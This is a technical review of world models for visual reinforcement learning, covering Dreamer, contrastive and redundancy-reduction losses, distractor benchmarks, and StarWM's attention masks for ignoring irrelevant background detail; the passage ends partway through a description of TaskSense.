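# World models that ignore irrelevant visual detail: contrastive losses, interventions and generalisation to new scenes

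## World models, irrelevant visual detail and tests in new scenes

A world model is a learned predictor of how an agent's surroundings change when the agent acts. Given past camera images and motor commands, plus one further command, it predicts the next situation and the reward, a number that scores progress on the task. In reinforcement learning, an agent uses such rewards to improve by trial and error. A good world model saves many of these trials because the agent can try out actions in the model, which takes some computation, instead of on a robot.

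Camera images contain much more information than a task requires. A robot opening a door needs the position of the handle. The texture of the door and the shine of the handle are irrelevant, as Srivastava, Talbott and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Robotic Control from Pixels using Contrastive Recurrent State-Space Models*. Properties like these, which can change without changing the task, are called nuisance factors. A distractor is a nuisance factor that an experimenter adds on purpose, such as a video playing behind the robot. A world model that stores such details uses capacity on them and may fail when they change.

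Which visual details are irrelevant depends on the task. In *STARWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) classify the contents of an image by three criteria: whether past states and actions predict them, whether the agent's actions influence them, and whether they affect the reward. A drifting cloud may be predictable, but the agent cannot move it and the reward does not depend on it. The agent also cannot move the target that a robot arm must reach, but the reward does depend on that target. Much of the difficulty in this field comes from training signals that select details by one criterion when the task depends on another.

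### Planning and learning inside the model

An agent can use a world model to search for good actions each time it has to act. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced one such agent, PlaNet. At each step, PlaNet draws many candidate action sequences from a bell curve, runs each one through the model and adds up the predicted rewards. It then refits the bell curve to the best candidates and draws again. After several rounds, it carries out the average action for the current step, takes in the next image and restarts the search. PlaNet reached better final performance than A3C, an algorithm without a world model, with on average 200 times less interaction with the environment.

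Dreamer, a later family of agents, moves this work into training. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, DreamerV3, which consists of a world model, an actor network that chooses actions and a critic network that estimates how much reward will follow. The actor and the world model generate artificial trajectories with a prediction horizon of 16 steps, starting from situations in the agent's stored experience. The critic estimates the rewards beyond that horizon, and training makes the actor more likely to choose actions with higher estimated totals. In the real environment, the agent samples actions from the actor without search. With one fixed configuration, DreamerV3 outperformed specialised algorithms across more than 150 tasks.

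PlaNet's search and Dreamer's actor and critic all work on the latent state, the model's compact vector summary of the current situation, so neither agent generates images when it chooses an action. Both models contain a decoder that turns latent states back into images, but it is there to provide a training signal. A designer can therefore restrict the decoder, or replace it with another training signal, without changing the planner or actor.

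### The recurrent state-space model

PlaNet introduced the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which Dreamer also uses. Its latent state combines a deterministic memory $h_t$ with a random part $z_t$. The image at time $t$ is $o_t$, the action is $a_t$ and the reward is $r_t$. One step of the model runs as follows.

1. The memory moves forward. A recurrent network computes $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ from the previous latent state and the last action.
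2. From the memory alone, the model computes a probability distribution over the random part, $p(z_t \mid h_t)$. This is the prior, a forecast made without the new image.
3. The new image arrives. An encoder, usually a convolutional network, compresses it, and the model combines the result with the memory into a corrected distribution, the posterior $q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)$. The model draws $z_t$ from it.
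4. Small networks called heads read the pair $(h_t, z_t)$. One predicts the reward, another predicts whether the episode continues ($c_t$), and the decoder reconstructs the image.

The model receives no new images during planning or in Dreamer's artificial trajectories, so it skips the encoder and samples $z_t$ from the prior at each step.

The latent state has both a deterministic and a random part because a purely deterministic model cannot represent several possible futures, and a planner easily exploits its errors. A purely random model has trouble carrying information across many steps. Both parts proved crucial in the PlaNet experiments. In the DreamerV3 version that Zhang and colleagues ran, $h_t$ has 512 numbers and $z_t$ consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each, while a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers. The latent state is therefore too small to keep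 everything in the image, and the loss determines what is left out.

### The training loss

In compact form, the loss that a Dreamer-style model minimises is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_q \sum_t \Big[ -\ln p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid h_t, z_t) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\big) \Big].$$

The image term is large when the decoder's reconstruction differs from the real image. If the decoder's output is a Gaussian with fixed variance, this term amounts to the squared error over all pixels, so a background that fills most of the frame can dominate it. The reward and continuation terms penalise wrong predictions of those two quantities. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the posterior, computed with the image, and the prior, computed without it. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution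 is from another, and is zero only when the two agree. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the KL term.

The KL term trains the prior to forecast the posterior, and it also trains the posterior to contain only what the prior can forecast. DreamerV3 separates these two effects, with a weight of 1 for improving the forecast and 0.1 for simplifying the posterior. A latent state that contains almost nothing would satisfy both trivially, because it is perfectly predictable. To discourage this, DreamerV3 uses free bits: it stops applying the KL terms once they fall below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), so that training concentrates on the prediction terms.

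Hafner and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing the strength of DreamerV3's KL penalty. Earlier world models needed a strong penalty to simplify the latent state in complex three-dimensional scenes, which contain much detail that control does not require. In games with static backgrounds, a single pixel may matter, and the same penalty would erase it. DreamerV3 combines free bits with a small weight on the KL term so that one setting works for both cases. But the KL term penalises information that is hard to predict, whether or not it is relevant. A video that loops smoothly behind a robot becomes quite predictable after a while, and the penalty for keeping it in the latent state is then small.

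### Contrastive losses and collapse

A contrastive loss trains a model to match embeddings instead of reconstructing images. The encoder turns each image into an embedding, a vector of numbers, and training adjusts the network so that matching (positive) pairs of embeddings score higher than mismatched (negative) ones. In the recurrent world model of Srivastava and colleagues, a positive pair is the embedding the model predicts for a given moment and the embedding of the actual image at that moment. Negative pairs combine the same prediction with embeddings of images from other moments and other sequences in the training batch.

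The usual form of the loss is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. With a score $s_+$ for the positive pair and scores $s_1, \dots, s_{N-1}$ for the negatives,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\ln \frac{e^{s_+}}{e^{s_+} + \sum_{j} e^{s_j}}.$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right candidate among $N$. Suppose the positive pair scores 2 and three negative pairs score 0 each. Since $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^0$ is 1, the probability is 7.39 / 10.39, or about 0.71, and the loss is about 0.34. If the encoder instead produces the same vector for every image, all four scores are equal, so the probability is one quarter and the loss is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39.

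An encoder that maps different observations to nearly the same embedding has collapsed. InfoNCE penalises this, as the example shows, because a constant embedding leaves the loss at the level of random guessing. Some world models instead minimise the squared distance between the predicted and actual embeddings of the next image. A constant encoder brings that distance to zero, so these models need additional loss terms or special training techniques to keep the embeddings apart.

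An embedding that avoids collapse may still record irrelevant differences between images. If every sequence in a batch has its own background video, the background alone can distinguish most negatives from the positive. Zhang and colleagues observe that contrasting consecutive frames with random ones favours any content that stays constant within an episode and differs between episodes, whether or not it is relevant to the task. What the embedding records therefore depends on the choice of negatives as well as the loss function.

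InfoNCE can also be interpreted in terms of mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Van den Oord and colleagues show that $\ln N$ minus the expected loss is a lower bound on the mutual information between the context and the future observation. In the example with four candidates, an average loss of 0.34 would give a bound of about 1.05 nats, and the bound could never exceed 1.39. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) argues that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information and modifies it so that the estimates become accurate. The modification did not improve performance on later tasks, which casts doubt on the idea that contrastive learning works by capturing as much information as possible. The paper attributes the benefit to learning a structured density ratio, that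 is, how much more probable an observation is in its context than in general. A low InfoNCE loss is therefore weak evidence that a world model's latent state contains the right information.

### Augmentation, style interventions and inverse dynamics

One way to make an encoder ignore a visual property is to vary that property in the training images. An augmentation does this by randomly altering an image, for example by cropping, blurring or recolouring it. If two altered copies of the same frame form a positive pair, the encoder lowers the loss by recording what the copies share.

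Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms*, describe data augmentation in causal terms. They assume that each image arises from content, which matters for later tasks, and style, which does not. When the task is to tell dogs from giraffes, the parts of the animals are content, and the background, lighting and camera lens are style. A style intervention deliberately changes an image's appearance without changing its content. Real interventions are seldom possible on stored photographs, so they use augmentations instead. Their method, ReLIC, adds a penalty to the contrastive loss when the model's predictions differ between augmentations. They conclude from their analysis that the contrastive loss alone does not guarantee that a representation will generalise, and that the explicit penalty is necessary.

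This approach depends on the choice of augmentations. As Mitrovic and colleagues note, nobody knows in advance which parts of the data are content and which are style, so the list of augmentations implicitly defines the difference. Converting images to grey changes only style for a robot learning to walk, but it removes content for a car that has to stop at red lights. A fixed list also covers only some of the changes that can occur in the world.

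The assumption that style is independent of content is also strong. In photographs, for example, camels tend to appear with sand. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) drops this assumption and lets content influence style, but not the reverse. It treats an augmented image as a counterfactual, the picture that would have resulted if the content were the same but the style had been sampled differently. World-model research has its own causal theory, which concerns features that predict equally well in every environment.

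Inverse dynamics instead uses the agent's own actions as the training signal. A small network receives the embeddings of two consecutive observations and predicts the action that led from one to the other. For continuous actions the loss is $\lVert \phi(e_t, e_{t+1}) - a_t \rVert^2$, where $e_t$ is the embedding at time $t$ and $\phi$ is the small network. A video in the background contains no information about the robot's motor commands, so storing it does not lower this loss. The loss also discourages collapse, because an encoder that gives every observation the same embedding cannot predict the actions. However, it can miss things that matter to the task but that the agent does not move. According to Zhang and colleagues, inverse dynamics gives no signal for static goals or passively moving objects. A latent state learned from this loss alone could track a robot arm precisely and omit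 the target it should reach.

### The control benchmarks

Most experiments on distractors build on the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies with tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, catching a ball in a cup or making a two-legged walker walk. Tassa, Doron and colleagues designed it so that scores are comparable between tasks (*DeepMind Control Suite*, 2018). In all benchmark tasks, the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the return, the sum of the rewards, lies between 0 and 1,000. A score of 1,000 is usually unattainable. *dm_control* (2020), a later description of the software, treats any score below 800 as clearly sub-optimal.

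The original suite cannot measure whether an agent ignores irrelevant detail, because it contains hardly any. The camera, the lighting and the background are fixed, so every change in the image reflects a change in the task. Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021), in *The Distracting Control Suite*, added three kinds of distractor to six of the tasks and left the physics untouched:

- random videos from the DAVIS 2017 dataset in the background
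- random colours on all bodies
- random camera positions, with changes of angle, distance and roll.

Each distractor either stays fixed for an episode (static) or changes smoothly from frame to frame (dynamic). A scale from 0 to 1 sets the strength of colour and camera changes, and the number of videos sets the difficulty of the background. The "easy" benchmark combines colour, camera and background distractors at a strength of 0.1 with four videos, and the "medium" benchmark combines them at a strength of 0.2 with eight videos.

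Combined distractors reduced performance more than their separate effects suggest. QT-Opt with random cropping, an agent without a world model, had an average return of 820 in the suite without distractors. For dynamic distractors at medium strength, multiplying the separate effects of camera, colour and background changes predicts that the agent would keep 39 per cent of that score. With all three combined, it kept 13 per cent, a return of 103. Agents in this setting barely outperformed a "blind" control run, in which the camera faced away from the scene.

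The order of frames in a background video also matters. Zhang and colleagues compare videos that run in their natural order with videos whose frames appear at random. A world model can predict the background when the frames run in order, but random frames are pure noise. A loss that selects for predictable content can therefore filter out the random frames but fail to filter out the natural-order video, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which the experimenters used.

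### Three tests of invariance

An agent's behaviour or latent state is invariant to a nuisance factor if it stays the same when the factor changes. Papers often use "robustness to distractors" to describe results from quite different kinds of experiment. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) classifies evaluations by how many environment settings the agent trains on (one, a small set or all of them) and by whether the test settings fall inside or outside the training range.

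| Test | Scenes in training | Scenes in test |
|---|---|---|
| Same distractors | Distractors present | The same distractors |
| New distractors | Many varied distractors | Different examples of the same kind |
| Clean training | One scene without distractors | Distractors absent from training |

A high score with the same distractors in training and testing shows that an agent can learn the task in spite of them, but not that it would ignore new ones. The agent may have learned each background individually, which is quite feasible with two or four videos. Stone and colleagues ran all three designs, and in this one scores fell as the number of training videos rose. If the encoder discarded backgrounds, the number of videos should have little effect on scores. The decline fits agents that learn backgrounds one by one, although learning may also just become harder with more variety.

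Testing with new distractors rules out the possibility that an agent succeeds by memorising the training backgrounds. Srivastava and colleagues, for instance, train with 60 DAVIS videos and test with 30 others. Success in such a test shows that the invariance extends to other natural videos behind a simulated robot, but not whether it extends to a different kind of change, such as a new camera angle. Stone and colleagues found that scores on unseen videos improved as the set of training videos grew, then levelled off.

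The strictest design trains agents without visual distractors, so nothing in their experience marks the background as irrelevant. The agents are then tested zero-shot, with no further learning in the new conditions. In this setting, Stone and colleagues found large differences between nuisance factors, which a single robustness score would not show. The best agents lost half their score at a colour strength of 0.6, at a camera strength of 0.2, and when an unseen background made up less than a tenth of the blend with the original one. Training with distractors helped a good deal for backgrounds but little for colour.

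A world model trained in clean scenes can fail in a new scene even if its latent state holds little background detail. A background that never changes carries no information, so the decoder can reproduce it without the latent state. The failure can start in the encoder, which produces unfamiliar outputs for unfamiliar images. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) argues that world models are especially vulnerable to this because they feed their own predictions back into themselves, so the initial error grows with every step. Training in a clean scene also doesn't guarantee that the encoder receives clean images. Park and colleagues blend unrelated photographs into half of their training images, which helps prepare the model for unfamiliar backgrounds. Success in a test with new backgrounds is real, but may be partly due to the augmentation.

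*RL-ViGen* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) has made clean training a standard protocol, in which each agent trains in one fixed scene and is tested zero-shot in others. The benchmark covers locomotion, table-top manipulation, dexterous hands, driving and indoor navigation. Its tests change the appearance, lighting, camera view, scene layout or robot's body, though not every change applies to every task. The original comparison included eight algorithms, none of which learns a world model. Good scores in the training scene did not guarantee good scores elsewhere. No algorithm did best everywhere, and all of them did poorly when the road layout or the robot's body changed.

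Park and colleagues apply the protocol to world models, using six DeepMind Control tasks with seven distractors: agent colour, background colour, background video, camera position, and the position, colour and movement of the light. Each distractor has an easy and a hard version. DreamerV3, trained without distractors, scored an average of 635 across these conditions. Park and colleagues note that most earlier work tested only background colours and videos.

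A small drop in return between the training scene and new scenes can also mislead. In the driving tasks of RL-ViGen, an algorithm called DrQ appeared to generalise to some degree, but Yuan and colleagues suspect that its policy had degenerated and produced the same distribution of actions for very different images. Such a policy would ignore bends in the road as well as rain and darkness. Papers therefore need to report the return in the training scene alongside test returns, with evidence that the agent still responds to what matters for the task.

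## Dreamer and StarWM: reconstructing every pixel or only selected regions

Dreamer trains its latent state mainly by reconstructing the camera image. This signal is available at every step and needs no reward, but it weights every pixel equally, whether the pixel shows the robot or the wall behind it. Some researchers have therefore removed the decoder, while others keep it and restrict what the latent state has to reproduce.

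### Why a pixel loss favours large areas

Take a single-channel image of 64 by 64 pixels, 4,096 in total. A moving background fills 3,891 of them, a ball fills 9 and a robot fills the rest. Suppose that, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the reconstruction is wrong by 0.1 on each background pixel and by 0.5 on each ball pixel. The squared errors add up to

$$3{,}891 \times 0.1^2 = 38.9 \quad \text{}, \qquad 9 \times 0.5^2 = 2.25 \quad \text{(ball)}.$$

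The background adds about 17 times as much to the loss as the ball does, although an error of 0.5 may make the ball unrecognisable. Drawing the ball perfectly would lower the loss by 2.25. Reducing the background error from 0.1 to 0.097 would lower it by about the same amount, and nobody would notice the difference. If the latent state has room for only one of these improvements, the loss does not favour the ball, even when the task is to catch it.

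Zhang and colleagues call this effect reconstruction bias. It matters most when the background changes. Dreamer's KL term penalises unpredictable detail, but only after the encoder has compressed the whole image into one vector that mixes the robot with the background.

### The case for reconstruction

Reconstructing images nevertheless worked best on most tasks in experiments with the first version of Dreamer. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) compared it with a contrastive loss and with predicting rewards alone, on 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The contrastive version solved about half of the tasks, and reward prediction alone was not sufficient. In principle, predicting rewards should be enough to learn everything a task requires, but only with a large and varied dataset. When data is limited and rewards are rare, most images provide almost no training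 signal.

The contrastive version replaced the decoder with a network that predicts the latent state $s_t$ from the image $o_t$. Training maximised

$$\ln q(s_t \mid o_t) - \ln \sum_{o'} q(s_t \mid o'),$$

where $o'$ runs over the images in the training batch. The first term makes the latent state predictable from its own image, and the second makes it hard to predict from other images, which prevents collapse. Hafner and colleagues note that such an objective can extract only a limited amount of information efficiently. Their batches held 50 sequences of 50 images, so if all 2,500 images serve as candidates, the lower bound on mutual information cannot exceed $\ln 2{,}500$, or about 7.8 nats.

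*Dreaming* (2020), which also omits reconstruction, describes the resulting drop in performance as significant. However, this result concerns one contrastive loss, which matches a latent state with an image that the model has already used to compute that state. Temporal predictive coding, a later method, instead contrasts predictions across time.

Later versions of Dreamer still depended on the decoder. The DreamerV2 paper, *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), tested this by blocking gradients, the signals through which a loss changes a network's parameters. When the reconstruction loss could no longer shape the latent state, performance fell on 51 Atari games, rose on 3 and stayed level on 1. For DreamerV3, Hafner and colleagues blocked either the reconstruction gradients or those from reward and value prediction on 14 varied tasks. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction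 gradients. They contrast this with earlier algorithms, which often learn only from task-specific signals, and suggest that such a world model could also learn from data without rewards.

Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026, *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*) more recently tested world models learned without task rewards. Their agents explored in response to 24 kinds of internal reward, such as curiosity about transitions that the model predicts badly. Task rewards trained a separate predictor and actor but could not alter the world model. Keller and colleagues then measured how well the agents performed tasks before any task-directed practice. They compared DreamerV3 with R2-Dreamer and NE-Dreamer, which have no decoder. NE-Dreamer predicts the embedding of the next image.

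DreamerV3 generally did better, and curiosity combined with reconstruction gave the strongest overall results. In Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting played from images, the best combination reached 51 per cent of the score of an agent trained with task rewards. However, objectives that reward an agent for producing distinguishable outcomes worked better without a decoder in Craftax, and R2-Dreamer transferred well between walking tasks when it received joint measurements instead of images. The models also differed in their auxiliary networks and loss weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the decoder.

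These results support using reconstruction to put useful information in the latent state when rewards are rare or absent. The experiments did not test the pixel-area problem, because the control tasks, Atari games and Craftax had no added background videos.

### R2-Dreamer: matching embeddings without a decoder

Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, remove DreamerV3's decoder and leave its dynamics, reward prediction, actor and critic in place. A linear layer projects the latent state to a vector $k_t$ of the same length as the image embedding $e_t$. For each training batch, the model computes a matrix $C$ in which $C_{ij}$ is the correlation between entry $i$ of $k_t$ and entry $j$ of $e_t$. A batch contains 16 sequences of 64 steps, so each correlation uses 1,024 pairs. The new loss is

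$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \alpha \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2,$$

with $\alpha = 0.0005$. The first sum makes each entry of $k_t$ vary together with the corresponding entry of $e_t$. The second discourages different entries from repeating the same information, which is why Morihira and colleagues call this a redundancy-reduction loss. They adapted it from Barlow Twins, a method for learning from photographs. If the encoder collapses, no entry of $e_t$ varies, all correlations are zero and the first sum stays large.

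The loss compares entries of an embedding, so the number of pixels an object covers doesn't directly affect its weight in the loss. But the loss doesn't distinguish relevant entries from irrelevant ones, so if the encoder records the background in some entries, the loss still trains the latent state to match them.

R2-Dreamer was competitive with DreamerV3 and other strong agents on 20 DeepMind Control tasks and 50 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. Training it for a million environment steps on the Walker Walk task took 4.4 hours on one graphics card, compared with 7.0 hours for the same code with a decoder. The heavily optimised original implementation of DreamerV3 took 6.6 hours.

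R2-Dreamer's clearest gain came on DMC-Subtle, a set of five control tasks in which Morihira and colleagues shrank the objects that matter. They reduced the ball in Ball in Cup to a twelfth of its size, the width of the pole in Cartpole to a twentieth and the target in Reacher to a third. R2-Dreamer substantially outperformed the other agents, including DreamerV3 and a Dreamer trained with InfoNCE. They also covered parts of the Reacher image to find out which ones affected each agent's behaviour. The influence was concentrated on the target for R2-Dreamer and more spread out for the other agents.

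DMC-Subtle also shows a risk of augmentation. Adding random shifts to the training images barely helped R2-Dreamer on the standard tasks and made it significantly worse on DMC-Subtle, probably because a shift can distort or remove an object that covers only a few pixels. By contrast, DreamerPro, an earlier model without a decoder, depends on these shifts. Without them, it performed almost as badly as a Dreamer with no visual training objective.

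Morihira and colleagues suggest that R2-Dreamer may also be robust to moving backgrounds, but did not test this. Zhang and colleagues have since tested it and found that its robustness depends on the order of the video frames.

### Splitting the latent state

Another group of methods keeps the decoder but divides the latent state into parts, so that the agent can ignore the part that holds distractors. Zhang and colleagues review three of them:

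- Task Informed Abstractions (TIA) trains two world models that reconstruct the image together. An adversarial loss removes information about the reward from one of them, leaving it with the irrelevant content.
- Denoised MDP sorts information into four groups according to whether the agent controls it and whether it affects the reward.
- Iso-Dream uses inverse dynamics to separate what the agent controls from what it does not, and predicts the two parts separately. Iso-Dream++ is a later version.

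According to Zhang and colleagues, TIA is brittle when rewards are rare, and what it learns for one task does not transfer to another. They also object that all the methods in this group depend on a careful balance between two kinds of loss. Reconstruction trains the shared encoder to preserve everything in the image, while the separating losses push particular content into particular parts of its output. Other methods avoid this problem by using masks from the simulator or a pretrained segmentation model to locate the relevant regions, but this outside information may not be available.

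### How StarWM works

StarWM (Zhang et al., September 2026) makes the separation earlier, while the features still correspond to positions in the image. It changes DreamerV3's encoder and decoder but keeps its RSSM and actor-critic training.

1. The encoder turns the image into an 8 by 8 grid of feature vectors, $F_t$.
2. An attention module compares four learned query vectors with the 64 grid positions. For each query it produces 64 weights that sum to 1 and form a soft mask over the image. The matrix $A_t$ contains all four masks.
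3. The model uses each mask to compute a weighted average of the grid features. Two losses train the masks through these averages, which together form the vector $u_t$. The inverse-dynamics loss requires the model to predict the action from $u_t$ and $u_{t+1}$. The temporal contrastive loss requires $u_t$ to resemble $u_{t+1}$ more than the features $\tilde{u}$ of a random frame from the batch.
4. The rest of the model receives a copy of the masks behind a stop-gradient. The numbers pass through unchanged, but no gradient flows back. Reconstruction errors and errors in the latent dynamics therefore cannot move the masks.
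5. In the dynamics stream, the copied masks select features and their coordinates, and only these enter the RSSM. The decoder takes the resulting latent state, predicts the selected features and places them back at the masked positions.
6. In the residual stream, a separate small autoencoder compresses the whole image to 128 numbers and reconstructs the background. The RSSM never receives these numbers, and the agent does without them in its artificial trajectories.
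7. The decoder blends the two streams on the grid, $\hat{F}_t = \hat{F}^{\text{fg}}_t \odot M_t + \hat{F}^{\text{bg}}_t \odot (1 - M_t)$, and turns the result into an image. Here "fg" marks the dynamics stream, "bg" the residual stream, and $M_t$ is the sum of the four masks, capped at 1 in each position.

With a projection $\phi$ and a temperature $\tau$ of 0.1, the contrastive loss in step 3 is

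$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ctr}} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\frac{\phi(u_t)^\top \phi(u_{t+1})}{\tau}\right) - \ln \sigma\!\left(-\frac{\phi(u_t)^\top \phi(\tilde{u})}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts a score into a number between 0 and 1.

StarWM still reconstructs the whole image and sums the squared error over all pixels. In the example above, the background would still add 38.9 to the loss, but the residual stream can now reduce that error, so the latent state no longer has to store the background to reduce the loss. Since the weights of each query sum to 1, the four masks together amount to at most 4 of the 64 grid positions, and the latent state accounts for at most a sixteenth of the blended grid.

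The residual stream could in principle reconstruct everything, including the robot, leaving nothing for the latent state to reconstruct. The stream's narrow bottleneck and a KL penalty discourage this. Zhang and colleagues set the penalty ten times higher at the start of training, before the masks locate the robot, and lower it over the first 15,000 steps.

### What the latent state retains

Researchers can test what a latent state contains by training a probe, a small network that predicts one property of the scene from that state while the world model stays frozen. Zhang and colleagues built NoisyShape, a simple environment for such tests. Each image shows a circle, triangle, square or pentagon in one of three sizes and four colours. The agent's four actions step forwards or backwards through either a fixed cycle of colours or a fixed cycle of shape and size combinations. The shape's position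 and the video frame behind it change at random with every step. Rewards are random noise, so they can't be used to work out which features matter.

The probes read the latent state immediately after the model encoded an image, and again after the model predicted 15 steps without new images. The table gives their accuracy in per cent at both points.

| Model | Colour | Shape | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
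| DreamerV3 | 99.9 / 99.7 | 69.4 / 29.0 | 98.9 / 87.5 |
| R2-Dreamer | 99.4 / 71.4 | 37.9 / 25.4 | 74.5 / 33.3 |
| StarWM | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.9 / 99.6 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| Chance | 25.0 | 25.0 | 33.3 |

DreamerV3 retained almost no information about the shape but encoded the random position almost perfectly. R2-Dreamer, which has no decoder, performed poorly from the start, so removing the decoder did not by itself make the latent state selective. Iso-Dream++ also failed to filter out irrelevant content. Denoised MDP could not be included in the comparison because it needs informative rewards.

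StarWM's latent state held little information about the shape's position. To test whether the model could still represent positions at all, Zhang and colleagues made the shape move along a predictable path. The probe's mean squared error for position then fell to 0.0008 right after encoding and was 0.015 after 15 steps, far below the chance level of 0.135. In the same experiment, a probe's accuracy at identifying which of 20 background images the model had received was 82 per cent with DreamerV3 and 5 per cent, the chance level, with StarWM.

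Two further variants test the pixel-area explanation. When two shapes of different sizes appeared together, a probe recognised the smaller one in DreamerV3's latent state only 40 per cent of the time, even immediately after encoding. With StarWM, it did so about 99 per cent of the time, and about 92 per cent after 15 steps. The pixel-area explanation predicts this gap. But DreamerV3 also had difficulty on a plain white background, where it retained the shape perfectly over 15 steps when the position was fixed, but accuracy fell to 68 per cent when the position was random. Unpredictable movement of the relevant object can therefore harm the latent state even when there is no background detail to reconstruct.

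### Returns with sequential and random video

Zhang and colleagues then trained agents on six DeepMind Control tasks with video covering the entire background, including the ground. Training lasted 3 million steps with sequential video and 1 million with random frames. The table gives average returns over three runs, with the sequential condition first.

| Method | Walker Walk | Cartpole Swingup | Ball in Cup | Mean of six tasks |
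|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 327 / 517 | 160 / 144 | 118 / 23 | 165 / 247 |
| Denoised MDP | 93 / 184 | 161 / 141 | 168 / 138 | 96 / 109 |
| Iso-Dream++ | 98 / 210 | 140 / 122 | 16 / 52 | 55 / 105 |
| R2-Dreamer | 936 / 158 | 652 / 140 | 359 / 239 | 574 / 140 |
| StarWM | 905 / 851 | 309 / 563 | 114 / 98 | 437 / 472 |
| StarWM-R | 857 / 873 | 771 / 651 | 304 / 303 | 538 / 542 |

StarWM clearly outperformed DreamerV3 in both conditions, but it beat R2-Dreamer only with random frames. With sequential video, R2-Dreamer had the highest average, although its three runs on Ball in Cup varied so much that the standard deviation exceeded the mean. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to R2-Dreamer's redundancy-reduction loss, which they think suits backgrounds that change smoothly but gets little signal from random ones. Because the amount of training differed between the two conditions,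 it is harder to compare one method's results across them, but comparisons between methods within a condition are not affected.

The weak results of Denoised MDP and Iso-Dream++ are some evidence against splitting the latent state, but Zhang and colleagues ran both methods with the recommended default settings and did not tune them for these backgrounds.

Without distractors, StarWM averaged 794 and DreamerV3 averaged 826. Zhang and colleagues describe the two as matching, which fits most of the tasks, but on Cheetah Run StarWM scored 763 and DreamerV3 scored 895.

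The stop-gradients were essential. On Walker Walk with random frames, StarWM's return was 873 in this set of runs. When Zhang and colleagues let all gradients reach the masks, the return fell to 181 and the masks spread out almost evenly over the image. When they kept the masks isolated from the reconstruction loss but removed the inverse-dynamics and contrastive losses, the return fell to 135. In NoisyShape, all of these variants did well because the shape the agent controls is also the easiest thing to reconstruct, so the probe results alone would not have revealed the problem.

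All methods used the same pool of 100 background clips, and Zhang and colleagues don't describe a held-out set, so we can't tell from the returns how StarWM would perform with new videos.

### Objects that the agent does not move

StarWM's masks follow what the agent controls and what stays consistent over time. This can fail on the Reacher task, in which a robot arm has to touch a fixed target. With random frames, StarWM scored 690, DreamerV3 450 and R2-Dreamer 66. With sequential video, StarWM scored only 391, while DreamerV3 reached 881 and R2-Dreamer 947. Reconstructing every pixel at least rewards a model for recording the target.

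Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the contrastive loss, which favours whatever distinguishes one episode from another. With random frames, little besides the target distinguishes episodes, so the masks retain it. A video in its natural order identifies the episode just as well as the target does, and the masks drop the target. A NoisyShape variant with a second, passive object supports this explanation. Probes recovered that object's position well with random frames but hardly at all with sequential video.

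StarWM-R addresses this by adding a third signal for the masks, a network that predicts the reward from the selected features. It raised the return on Reacher with sequential video from 391 to 789, and on Cartpole from 309 to 771. In Cartpole, the default model's masks had drifted to the ends of the track, but with reward prediction they covered the cart and the pole. Ball in Cup with sequential video improved from 114 to 304, still far below the 948 StarWM achieved without distractors. StarWM-R also needs informative rewards to choose its regions, so it loses part of the reward-free learning that makes reconstruction attractive.

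StarWM's attention module is also limited by its 8 by 8 grid, which is coarse for small objects. When Zhang and colleagues halved the height and width of the walker, StarWM's return with random frames fell from about 850 to 350, although it remained ahead of the other methods. Delayed effects are another problem, because the inverse-dynamics loss relies on each action changing the very next image. With a delay of one to four steps, the share of attention on the object in NoisyShape fell from 85 per cent to between 35 and 44 per cent. Shifting the pair of images by the length of the delay largely restored this share, but the designer has to know the delay. StarWM also takes about as many GPU-hours to train as DreamerV3. The sequential-video runs took 94 GPU-hours per task, compared with 26 for R2-Dreamer.

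### TaskSense: masking the image before encoding

*TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026), published a month before StarWM, uses a related design that filters the image itself. A small network uses the latent state from the previous step to assign each of 64 image blocks a probability of being relevant. During training, the model draws a random mask $m_t$ with values between 0 and 1 from these probabilities. It multiplies the image by the mask, adds the mask as an extra channel so that the encoder can tell dark pixels from suppressed ones, and passes the result to DreamerV3's encoder. The decoder also receives the mask and reconstructs only the masked image.

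This changes the pixel loss more directly than StarWM does. Suppose the mask in the earlier example multiplies the background by 0.1 and leaves the ball unchanged. If the errors shrink in proportion, a background error of 0.1 becomes 0.01, and the total squared error over the 3,891 background pixels falls from 38.9 to 0.39. The ball still contributes 2.25 to the loss, which is now more than the background contributes.

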